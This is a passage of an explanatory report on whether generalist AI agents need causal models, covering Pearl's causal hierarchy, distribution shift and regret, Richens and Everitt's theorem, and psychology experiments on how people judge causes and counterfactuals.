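# Do generalist agents need to learn causal models?

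## What a causal model is, and what needing one would mean

A causal model describes what causes what in some part of the world. It predicts both what an observer will normally see there and what will happen if someone changes something. A generalist agent is a single system that performs many different tasks, often in different environments. AI researchers disagree about whether such an agent must learn a causal model to work well. Some hold that an agent cannot cope with changed conditions without one. Others reply that causal models are hard to learn, and that nobody built one into the most versatile systems.

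In a May 2024 talk on Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a medical example. Developers train an assistant to diagnose disease from records of people's symptoms, treatment and actual disease. People in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so the assistant learns to treat painkillers as a sign of illness. A new user takes painkillers every day, well or ill, because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The assistant mistakes them for a sign of illness, although nothing about the disease has changed.

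Suppose, for example, that one user in ten is ill, and that 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy take painkillers. Out of 1,000 users, 80 ill people and 45 healthy people take them, so 64% of painkiller-takers are ill. But among people on a standing prescription unrelated to the disease, only 10% are ill, the same as in the whole population.

### Variables, arrows and mechanisms

Everitt's graph of the case has four variables: demographics, disease, symptoms and painkillers. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A natural way to draw the arrows is from demographics to disease, from disease to both symptoms and painkillers, and from painkillers to symptoms.

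Under the usual definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one thing influences another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change made from outside the system. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler today influences how green the grass is tomorrow, because turning it on would change the grass. Painting the grass green tomorrow would not change the sprinkler today.

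Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes. In a causal Bayesian network the mechanism is a table of probabilities: how likely each value of the variable is, given each combination of values of its direct causes. The arrows may not form a loop. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

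Here V₁ to Vₙ are the variables, vᵢ is the value of Vᵢ, and paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes, or "parents". The bar means "given". The left-hand side is the joint distribution, the probability that all these values occur together. For the medical assistant, the product is P(demographics) × P(disease | demographics) × P(painkillers | disease) × P(symptoms | disease, painkillers).

A network can satisfy that equation without being causal. What makes it causal, as Richens and Everitt define the term, is that it also gives the right answer for every intervention. Pearl writes do(X = x) for forcing the variable X to take the value x. To calculate the result, one deletes the factor for X, since X no longer depends on its usual causes, and leaves every other factor alone:

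P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable Vᵢ except X

This "truncated" formula holds for combinations of values in which X equals x. All other combinations have probability zero. If the intervention sets several variables, the formula omits the factor for each one.

In the painkiller case, the standing prescription is do(painkillers = yes). This removes the factor P(painkillers | disease) but keeps the factors for disease, so the probability of illness stays at 10%. If we only observe that someone takes painkillers, all the factors stay, and the probability of illness is 64%.

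The joint distribution alone could not have settled this. The arrow could run the other way, so that painkillers caused the disease. If 12.5% of people took them, and 64% of takers and 2.3% of everyone else fell ill, the records would look just like the original ones. But forcing everybody to take painkillers would then make 64% of them ill. Hammond and colleagues likewise point out that without the graph, nobody could tell which factor to change in the sprinkler example.

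### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is about how an observation should change one's beliefs, written P(y | x). Doing is about the result of an action, written P(y | do(x)). Imagining is about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. This is called a counterfactual and is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives everyday examples. A shop's records show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is seeing. The records cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled the price, which is doing, because customers would change their behaviour. And no experiment can rerun the life of a patient who has taken a drug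 to find out how that patient would have fared without it, which is imagining.

Answers at different levels can point in opposite directions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an invented drug. One patient in four is naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example is a symptom that only resistant patients show.

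| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of the people who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Doing | What share would survive if everyone had to take it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody took it |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would the drug have saved? | About 2% |

The drug looks excellent from the records alone, because most of the people who got it would have done well anyway. But giving it to everyone would kill people. The counterfactual figures also show that the doctors were choosing well whom to treat, which the other two comparisons can't reveal. Hardly any of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and about nine in ten of the untreated survivors would have died of it.

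A causal Bayesian network can be used to answer questions about observations and interventions. Counterfactuals require a stricter model, called a structural causal model, in which direct causes and background factors fully determine each variable, and only the background factors are random. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a sprinkler that runs exactly when it is not raining, and grass that is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If the grass is green and the sprinkler is on, we can ask whether the grass would still be green had the sprinkler been off. We first infer from the running sprinkler that it is not raining. We then switch the sprinkler off in the model, keep the weather the same, and recalculate the colour of the grass. With neither rain nor the sprinkler, the grass would not be green.

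Knowledge from one level of this ladder can easily be used to answer questions at lower levels, but rarely at higher ones. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined, however much data and computing power the analyst has. Someone who already knows part of the causal graph can sometimes answer those questions using data from a lower level. Their table of the hierarchy lists supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples) under seeing, and reinforcement learning (in which an agent acts and learns from rewards) under doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes a version of the table that replaces reinforcement learning with multi-armed bandits, a much simpler problem in which an agent keeps choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Both tables leave the machine-learning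 entry for imagining blank.

### Shifts, policies and regret

A distribution shift is a difference between an agent's training and testing conditions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) treats such shifts as interventions, whether or not anyone intended them, that change some mechanisms and leave the others unchanged. In the medical assistant example, only the mechanism that decides who takes painkillers changes.

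A "soft" intervention gives a variable a new probability table instead of forcing it to one value, as when an advertising campaign persuades a third of healthy people to take painkillers. Adding noise to a measurement and moving the objects in a picture also count as interventions. Richens and Everitt concede that some shifts do not fit the scheme naturally. Their examples are selection bias, where the way cases enter the data becomes skewed, and changes to the set of variables.

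To state how well an agent copes with a shift takes two more terms. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a form suited to agents with many tasks: the policy takes the whole history of observations and actions so far, together with the current task, and returns a probability for each possible action. Regret is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy in the same conditions:

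regret = E[U] under the best policy − E[U] under the agent's policy

U is the utility, a number that scores the outcome, and E[U] is its average.

Let U be 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose for simplicity that the assistant sees only whether a person takes painkillers. In training, it learns to diagnose people who take painkillers as ill and everyone else as healthy. This is right for 935 people in 1,000, and no other rule with the same information does better, so its regret is zero. Now suppose everyone takes painkillers on a standing prescription. The same rule declares all 1,000 people ill and is right about 100. The best rule would declare them all healthy and be right about 900. Changing one mechanism has raised regret from zero to 0.8, which could not have been predicted from the assistant's training score.

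### World models and causal models

Much of the argument over agents is about "world models", a term people use loosely. Zhu finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and remarks that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrow definition from reinforcement learning, in which a world model is an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

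That is less than a causal model over separate variables. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, use the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue one, where the red block may be leaning on the blue. A table of transitions over whole states could give the right outcome for every push without a separate entry for what holds the red block up. It would still be right if somebody moved a block by hand, because it covers the new position too. But if somebody glued the red block down, many of the table's entries would be wrong, with nothing to mark which ones, while a causal model would need only one mechanism replaced. Similarly, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), an internal state good enough for predicting what comes next may be unfit for counterfactuals unless it divides into separate causal parts.

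The phrase "given the agent's action" can also mislead, because what usually follows an action may differ from what the action causes. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a language-model agent that handles online orders. The agent has often seen a payment update followed by a change in the shipment, and it predicts this sequence accurately. But if a hidden factor, such as a customer's confirmation, causes both, the agent may change the payment record itself and find that the shipment does not change as predicted.

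Song and Cai put a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear model with bell-curve noise. The best purely observational predictor has an average squared error of at least γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, V describes how that effect enters, and μ is the amount by which intervening shifts the hidden factor's expected value. The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more records of the same kind cannot remove the error.

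Kori and Russo state when predicting an outcome from an action amounts to predicting the action's effect. Either the agent's actions in the data must have been random, or nothing unmeasured can have influenced both action and outcome once the state is known. Every action must also have had some chance of occurring in each state. An agent that experiments in a world it can fully observe is well placed to meet these conditions. One that learns from recordings of other people's choices may well fail them, since those people may have known things that weren't recorded.

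### Having a model and needing one

Saying that the medical assistant "has" a causal model could mean any of three things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

A causal model is explicit if designers build it into a system or train the system to output it. For example, they might supply the graph of disease, symptoms and painkillers, or add a module that produces it. A causal model is implicit if a network learns to represent and use it without anyone building it in. To show that the assistant has an implicit model, researchers would have to find an internal signal that tracks the disease separately from the painkillers, and check that altering the signal changes the diagnosis in the right way.

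A causal model is recoverable if an outsider can calculate it from the agent's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the agent resembles it. With the figures above, an experimenter could tell the assistant that a growing share of healthy people take painkillers. An ideal assistant would stop diagnosing illness in painkiller-takers once that share passed about 9%. This threshold depends on how common the disease is and what share of ill people take painkillers, so the experimenter can learn something about both from it.

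Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that robust agents must have learned a causal model. They use "learned" in the recoverable sense, meaning that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves open how the model is represented inside the agent, and whether it is there at all. An outsider also has to know the agent's goal to calculate the model, since the same behaviour fits many different pairings of a goal with a model. Terminology varies, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) uses "implicit" for world models that can be extracted from a policy, which this report calls recoverable.

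"Needed" is just as ambiguous. The painkiller rule is a counterexample to what would be the strongest claim, that an agent needs a causal model to be competent at anything, even one task in fixed conditions. Nobody could have improved on the rule in training, and it contains only a correlation. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went much further, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting, with no internal representation of the world.

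A more careful claim is that an agent must have a causal model if it keeps its regret low across a wide range of changed conditions. The rival view is that other inductive biases may be enough. An inductive bias is a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, and deep networks have many non-causal ones. Richens and Everitt take the rival view seriously. An older body of work, transportability theory, determines what causal knowledge an agent needs to carry a policy over to new conditions, but only where all the agent's assumptions are causal. They write that it would be "proof by assumption" to conclude from this theory that every agent needs causal knowledge.

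Another version of the claim is that explicit causal models are the practical way for engineers to build capable agents. This claim and the one about shifts could each be true without the other. Even if every robust agent has a recoverable causal model, ordinary training might produce one without anybody designing for it. And an explicit model might greatly reduce the data an engineer needs, even if agents could in principle manage without one.

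### Everitt's list

In his 2024 talk, Everitt listed arguments for both answers. Under "yes" he put strong generalisation and transfer to new tasks, the needs of decision-making and planning, and humans' use of causal models. Schölkopf and colleagues explain the transfer argument. If a model's parts correspond to real mechanisms, most of them should still hold in a new environment, so an agent has only a few to relearn. For planning, the difference between observing a variable and changing it matters. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but breeding more storks would not raise those rates.

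As a reason to answer "no", Everitt wrote that causal models are hard to learn. A statistical model can be fitted efficiently to passive observations, but learning what causes what often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene, as Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge. Everitt added that causal models seem unnecessarily powerful. A causal Bayesian network predicts the effects of any intervention on its variables, while an agent only has to choose good actions. Richens and Everitt admit that one might expect even an optimal policy to encode relatively few causal relations, because it depends on how a single quantity, the utility, responds to change.

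The slide's last entry under "no" was that the leading systems do without explicit causal models. Richens and Everitt cite DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022 that performs many tasks, as one of the agents that challenge the causal view. The entry covers only explicit models, so it leaves open whether such systems contain implicit or recoverable ones.

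## 2000 to 2026: how people judge causes and what would have happened

One point on the "yes" side of Everitt's list was that humans use causal models. Psychologists could test this much more precisely after 2000. Pearl's causal networks gave them a benchmark for what a person with a given causal model should conclude, according to the entry on causal reasoning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

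### Seeing and doing

In *Seeing Versus Doing* (2005), Waldmann and Hagmayer asked whether people who have only watched a system can predict what would happen if somebody interfered with it. Fifty students at the University of Göttingen read about a supposed mechanism behind sleeping sickness in chimpanzees. Half of them read that mosquito bites make the animals produce a substance called pixin, that pixin raises both histamine and xanthan, and that xanthan raises sonin. A diagram showed these links as arrows and included a fifth substance. The students then read the records of 20 chimpanzees, ten with raised levels of every substance and ten with normal levels of every substance.

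The students next imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised sonin. In one question, a doctor examines the animals and finds raised histamine in all of them. Raised histamine is a sign of pixin, which leads to sonin, so the right answer is 20. In another question, the doctor gives all 20 an injection that raises histamine. The injection does not affect pixin, which half the animals can be expected to have, so the right answer is 10. On average the students answered 17.4 to the first question and 8.5 to the second.

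They could not have got the second answer from the records alone, because every animal in the records with raised histamine also had raised sonin. The other 25 students had the same records but a different diagram, in which histamine does lead to sonin through the other substances. Their average answers were 17.4 for the examination and 17.7 for the injection, and the right answer to both was 20. So the first group was not simply giving lower answers whenever a question mentioned an injection.

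The students did much worse when the doctor lowered histamine. That should also leave pixin unchanged, so 10 of the 20 animals should still have elevated sonin, but the students' answers averaged 4.8 with one diagram and 3.6 with the other. Some students said they thought lowering histamine below normal might lower sonin below normal too.

Waldmann and Hagmayer also describe an experiment by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado. People read that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that A and C had both happened. They were more likely to conclude that A had happened when they imagined someone preventing B than when they imagined observing that B was absent. This is correct, because preventing B gives no evidence about whether A happened.

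Children also learn from interventions. Alison Gopnik and colleagues found in 2004 that seeing the effects of interventions helped preschoolers work out simple causal structures. Waismeyer et al. (2015) describe an earlier experiment in which 24-month-olds watched an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect. On their turn, the toddlers acted on the object that had worked and looked in advance to where the effect would happen. The toddlers' behavior is weaker evidence than the students' answers, because a child could succeed by copying whatever had worked.

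Waldmann and Hagmayer told their students what caused what, and adults are less good at working this out for themselves. In a 2003 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people who only watched a system learned something about its causal structure. People who could intervene did somewhat better, but still fell far short of ideal performance.

### Replaying a collision without one of the balls

Asking what caused a particular event is different from asking what an action would do. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what makes something the cause of an event. According to process theories, a cause must pass something on to its effect, such as force. According to counterfactual theories, the effect would not have happened without the cause. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) comb
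ines the two in the counterfactual simulation model (CSM), a model of how people judge causes.

Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate in the wall. Did A cause B to go through? To test this, the CSM uses a physics engine, a program like those that move objects in video games. It starts from a full description of what happened, including the position of the walls and the gate and the path of each ball. It then removes ball A and runs the scene again.

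A viewer can't be sure where B would have gone. To represent this uncertainty, the CSM adds a small random change to B's direction at every time step, starting at the moment when the balls would have collided. It runs the scene many times and counts how often the outcome differs from the real one. In an example from Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, B misses the gate in three runs out of four, so the model is 75% certain that A caused B to go through. The formula is:

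P_W(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

C is the candidate cause, e is the actual outcome, e′ is the outcome in the simulation, and S is the description of what happened. The remove operation is like Pearl's do operator, except that it takes an object out of a scene instead of setting a variable to a value.

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But the clips differed in what actually happened, so a theory without counterfactuals might also explain the judgements.

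Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick would have blocked B anyway in one clip, but in the other the brick stands elsewhere and B would have gone in. The 82 participants judged that A had prevented B from going through when the way was clear, but not when the brick was in the way. They made the same kind of distinction when the clips differed in whether a teleport, which would have carried B to the gate, was on or off. A theory based only on the forces between the balls cannot explain this, because the forces were identical.

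Each participant made both causal and counterfactual judgements. The correlation between the two was 0.99 among those who answered the counterfactual questions first and 0.92 among those who answered the causal questions first. Practice may have raised the 0.99 figure, since participants saw a replay without ball A after each counterfactual question. The 0.92 figure better reflects what people do unprompted, because the causal questions did not mention counterfactuals.

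### More than one way to make a difference

The test of removing the cause fails when there are several causes. If two balls strike a third at the same moment, and either alone would have sent it through the gate, the third ball still goes through when one of them is removed. Yet people hold both responsible. In 2003 the psychologist David Mandel reported a related problem. People picked events that were necessary for an outcome when they said how it could have been undone, but events that were sufficient for it when they named its cause.

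Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that sufficiency also depends on counterfactuals, but different ones. The full CSM first checks whether a candidate cause made any difference, then measures four aspects of causation. In the table, e is only the outcome (through the gate or not), while Δe also includes exactly where and when it happened. "Others" means all the other candidate causes, and "change" means a slight shift in an object's starting position.

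| Aspect | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-maker | P_DM = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe ∣ S, remove(C)) | Without C, some detail of the outcome would have been different |
| Whether | P_W = P(e′ ≠ e ∣ S, remove(C)) | Without C, the outcome would not have happened |
| How | P_H = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe ∣ S, change(C)) | A slight shift in C would have altered some detail |
| Sufficient | P_S = P_W(C → e ∣ remove(others)) | With the others gone, C would have decided the outcome |
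| Robust | P_R = P_W(C → e ∣ change(others)) | With the others slightly shifted, C would still have decided it |

A weighted sum then gives the candidate's responsibility:

responsibility = α + P_DM × (β₁P_W + β₂P_H + β₃P_S + β₄P_R)

The theory does not fix the weights. Gerstenberg and colleagues estimated them from people's answers.

To test this version, they made 32 clips in which two balls might be responsible for what happened to a third. Eighty people judged what would have happened without one of the balls, and 41 others rated how responsible each ball was. With only the "whether" aspect, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.61. Adding "how" raised this to 0.82, and adding "sufficient" raised it to 0.87. The experiment could not test "robust" separately, because in these clips it was almost perfectly correlated with "whether".

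A rival model used only visible features of what happened, such as each ball's speed and whether it touched the target. Even with ten of these features, it reached only 0.77. The most useful by far was whether force had passed from the candidate to the target, which in these clips is the same as the CSM's "how", so a good part of the rival's success came from something the two models share. The gap between 0.77 and 0.87 is also weaker evidence than the pairs of identical collisions, where no model limited to visible features could have succeeded.

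The CSM still gets some cases wrong. Suppose that one ball knocks the target through the gate a moment before another would have done the same. Nearly everyone gave the ball that got there first a rating close to 100. With the fitted weights the model gives it only about 75:

11 + 0.23 × 29 + 1 × 25 + 1 × 32 ≈ 75

The 11 is α, and the other terms stand for "whether", "how" and "sufficient". The ball scores lower on "whether" because the target would probably have gone in without it. One could fix this by excluding from the simulation anything that made no difference to the real outcome, such as the ball that came too late. But the brick made no difference to the real outcome either, and people's judgements depended on it. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may ignore unused causes but not unused obstacles, and they leave the problem open.

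People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The version with three aspects was the best of the three versions for 39 of the 41 people, but its median correlation with an individual's ratings was only 0.64. Some people cared mostly about how the outcome came about, while others cared more about whether it would have happened anyway.

### Where people look

People's judgements can match a simulation's predictions even if they never ran a simulation in their heads. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by recording people's eye movements as they watched clips of two balls, A and B, colliding. They recruited 40 people and analysed the 30 with the most complete recordings, ten for each of three questions. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. Another judged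 whether B would have gone through without A. The third judged only the outcome, for example whether B had missed the gate completely.

Before the balls collided, 23% of the rapid eye movements in the causal group ended near the path that B would have taken without A, although nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to this group. The figure was 22% in the counterfactual group and 6% in the outcome group. People in the causal group looked along that path more often when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. The CSM also fitted their judgements better if they looked there more often (a correlation of 0.79, though from only ten people).

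These looks came before the collision, so they were predictions of what B would do if A were not there. In Pearl's terms, that is closer to doing than to imagining. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that the participants knew what question was coming and that working out B's path in advance was perhaps the best way to prepare for it. The distinction matters less than usual in these clips, because viewers could see everything relevant and so didn't have to infer hidden conditions from the outcome.

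### Bacon, a smoke alarm and the neighbours

Most everyday counterfactuals involve hidden conditions. In *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), Lucas and Kemp use an example in which smoke from cooking bacon sets off an alarm that disturbs the neighbours. The counterfactual question is whether the neighbours would still have been disturbed if the alarm had not gone off.

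In a structural causal model, the background factors here might include a draught that keeps smoke away from the alarm, or a barking dog that disturbs the neighbours anyway. Pearl's method holds such factors fixed in the imagined world, like the weather in the sprinkler example. Lucas and Kemp's "extended structural model" holds them only partly fixed. Each background factor U keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call stability, and otherwise takes a fresh value at its usual odds:

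P(U′ | U) = s × δ(U) + (1 − s) × P(U′)

U′ is the factor's value in the imagined world, and δ(U) puts all the probability on its actual value. When s = 1, all the background factors keep their actual values, and when s = 0, they are drawn afresh, independently of those values.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues put numbers on the example in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026). Suppose that the alarm disturbs the neighbours with probability 0.67, and that something else disturbs them with probability 0.20. When the alarm sounds, the probability that they are disturbed is 1 − 0.33 × 0.80, or 0.736. If they are disturbed, the probability that the other cause was present rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.736, or about 0.272. With stability at 0.5, the probability of the other cause in the imagined world is the average of 0.20 and 0.272, or about 0.236. Without the alarm, only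 the other cause could have disturbed the neighbours, so 0.236 is also the probability that they would have been disturbed.

The extended model can also reason backwards. Would the bacon still have been cooked if the alarm had been silent? That depends on why it was silent. Lucas and Kemp's own version of the example has different probabilities: bacon is on the stove 90% of the time and sets off the alarm 90% of the time, and nothing else does. With stability at 0.5, the chance of bacon in the imagined world starts at 0.95, and so does the chance that conditions let the smoke reach the alarm. If someone disabled the alarm, its silence says nothing about breakfast, and the chance of bacon stays at 0.95. If we merely imagine finding the alarm silent, either the bacon or the right conditions must have been missing. The chance of bacon then falls to:

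(0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Pearl's original method treats every counterfactual as an intervention, so in both cases it implies that the bacon would still be on the stove. People do reason backwards, and they do it more readily when they imagine an observation than when they imagine an intervention. Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments and reanalysed four by the psychologist Lance Rips. They report that their model fitted people's answers better than several alternatives, with the best fit at a stability of 0.53.

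### Five mice

Rehder and colleagues set a harder test. They taught 47 students at New York University about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C can each cause D. Students had to answer 11 questions about these relations correctly before they could go on. Each then made 56 judgements, of which 23 were ordinary inferences, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. Another 22 were counterfactuals about five particular mice. For instance, Harold had all four hormones, and students judged how likely he would have been to have A if B had been absent. In the other 11, they judged how far one hormone was responsible for another.

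The researchers compared four models. Lucas and Kemp's was the best fit for 40% of the students, and a new one, the exogenous sampler, was the best fit for 29%. In place of a stability setting, the sampler draws a limited number of random samples, which start from the background factors suggested by the actual case and drift towards the usual odds. The two models make similar predictions, but the sampler also describes steps a mind might go through, so researchers could test it against response times. Both rest on structural causal models, which Rehder and colleagues call functional causal models, and one or the other was the best fit for about 70% of the students.

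Both models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average answers. For individual students, the average correlation was lower, at 0.73 for judgements of responsibility and 0.64 for counterfactuals. Neither model captured every pattern in the answers. For example, one mouse had A, C and D but not B. The students thought D less likely without C than either model predicted, apparently because they assumed B would still be absent, whereas in the models B might have been present in the imagined world. About a fifth of the students hardly distinguished between counterfactual questions and ordinary ones, and their answers were best fitted by a baseline model that ignored the facts about the individual mouse.

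All four models, including the baseline, contain the causal relations the students had just learned. So the 70% helps show which kind of causal reasoning people use when someone has taught them a causal model. It is not evidence that 70% of people reason causally and the rest don't.

### Where people go wrong

People also make systematic mistakes. A causal network obeys the Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects provide further information about it. In the bacon example, if we know that the alarm is silent, hearing that the neighbours are disturbed should not affect our estimate of whether anyone cooked bacon, but it often does. If the alarm sounds and we learn that someone was cooking bacon, other explanations of the noise should become less likely. People do lower their estimates of those explanations, an adjustment called "explaining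 away", but by too little.

In 2020, Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed a model, the mutation sampler, to explain how people could make such errors even if they reason with causal networks. In this model, people have a causal network, but they judge probabilities by thinking of a few complete states of affairs instead of calculating with the network. They start from a typical state, in which everything is present or everything is absent, and move from state to state at random. They would reach the right probabilities with unlimited time, but if they stop early, their judgments stay too close to the starting state.

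Rehder and colleagues work this out for the bacon example with chains of 12 samples. If the alarm is silent, the correct probability of bacon is 0.25, whether or not the neighbours are disturbed. The sampler gives 0.22 when nothing is known about the neighbours and 0.26 when they are disturbed. These estimates differ because the sampler produces states in which everything is present too often, and in those states bacon and disturbed neighbours occur together.

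If psychologists can defend the causal model by putting any error down to hurried sampling, then no error counts against the model. The mutation sampler avoids this problem because it predicts particular errors, so evidence can count against it. A version adapted to counterfactuals did rather badly in the mouse experiment, where it gave the best fit for only 10% of the students. And some apparent violations may not be errors, since a person who suspects a further link between bacon and the neighbours has good reason to break the rule.

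Simulation accounts of intuitive physics have met a similar objection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites 2021 work by Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues on patterns of error in physical reasoning that seem incompatible with running a simulation. Ilona Bass and colleagues replied the same year that people may simulate only part of a scene because their mental resources are limited. This weakens the idea that people have an accurate physics engine in their heads. The CSM doesn't require that much accuracy, and it already allows for some inaccuracy by adding random noise around the correct path, but this noise doesn't capture people leaving out parts of a scene.

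People also do not always consult a model when they choose what to do. In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, people first choose between two options. Each option usually leads to its own place but sometimes leads to the other's, and a second choice there may earn a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the unusual place and the person is rewarded. Someone using a model of the task should switch options next time, because the other option leads to that place more often. Someone acting from habit will repeat the first choice. Daw's participants showed a mixture of the two. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that much of the apparent habit came from misunderstanding the task, and that people with better instructions relied mainly on a model. That model need only be a small table of which choice tends to lead where, which counts as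 a world model but need not separate the causes of anything.

### From people to other agents

The CSM is a theory of how people judge causes. Gerstenberg and colleagues state explicitly that it assumes people already have a causal model of the situation, so its success doesn't explain how they got one. In the chimpanzee and mouse experiments, the researchers supplied the causal arrows. These results show that adults can take a causal model from a page of text and apply it to new questions, but not that they would discover the same model by themselves.

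The experiments also suggest different kinds of model. The students' answers about chimpanzees fit a network with a few arrows. The physics engine in the CSM is more like a simulator of separate objects, and Gerstenberg and colleagues think ordinary structural equations leave out too much detail to explain judgements about collisions. In both cases, most of the evidence is for a recoverable model, since it comes from matching people's answers to calculations. The eye movements come closer to showing an implicit model, because they suggest that people work through the imagined path.

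This research shows in one narrow sense that an agent needs a causal model. Waldmann and Hagmayer's two groups had identical records but different diagrams, and the right answer about the injection was 10 for one group and 20 for the other, so nobody could have got both right from the records alone. But the experimenters designed the question to depend on the arrows in the diagrams. An agent's tasks and surroundings determine how often it meets such questions and whether it could find the right action by trial and error instead.

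Human use of causal models shows that they can serve a general intelligence, but not that every general intelligence needs one. People are a single example, with particular limits on memory and experience, and a system that had practised on far more cases than anyone sees in a lifetime might manage without one. Human errors don't show that causal models are unnecessary, either. People who misjudge probabilities in a four-hormone network still manage a huge range of tasks, so any causal knowledge that general competence requires evidently doesn't have to be exact.

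## 2012 to 2021: why sparse causal representations should generalise better

Everitt's first reason for answering "yes" was that causal models should help an agent generalise and transfer what it knows to new tasks. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues began to make this case for machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). Bengio, Deleu and colleagues extended it in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), and Schölkopf and colleagues gave it its fullest statement in 2021. The argument goes like this:

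1. The world consists of separate mechanisms, and changing one leaves the others as they were.
2. A typical change in conditions alters only a few of them.
3. A model with one part for each mechanism can therefore keep most of its parts when conditions change.
4. Since it has little to relearn, it can adapt from little data.

A model of this kind is a sparse causal representation. Each variable has few direct causes, and most changes in the world affect only a few parts of the model.

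### Separate mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations in Austria and Switzerland as an example. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, but air gets colder with height in much the same way in both. A model trained in Austria to predict temperature from altitude should therefore work in Switzerland, but one trained to predict altitude from temperature should not, because its predictions depend on how many stations are at each height.

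The general idea is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, intervening on one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1940s, the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a causal system leaves the others unchanged.

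The claim about information has a testable consequence for semi-supervised learning, in which a system trains on some examples with labels and others without. If the system has to predict an effect from its cause, the unlabelled examples should not help. They show how often each value of the cause occurs, which by the principle gives no information about how the cause produces the effect. Unlabelled examples may help a system that predicts a cause from its effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a nontrivial prediction of the 2012 paper, which supported it with results from three earlier studies.

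The second step of the argument is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some factors in the causal product. One reason to expect this, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that an agent can rarely influence many variables at once. They also admit that the assumption is hard to verify directly. A large change, such as moving a hospital's software to another country, might well alter many mechanisms together, and the model could then keep much less of what it had learned.

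### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of ill people in the medical assistant's records from 10% to 30%, while ill and healthy people are each as likely to take painkillers as before. A model can then keep its estimates of how likely each group is to take them.

| Model | What it stores | Before | During the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease → painkillers | Share of people who are ill | 10% | 30% |
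| | Share of the ill who take painkillers | 80% | 80% |
| | Share of the healthy who take painkillers | 5% | 5% |
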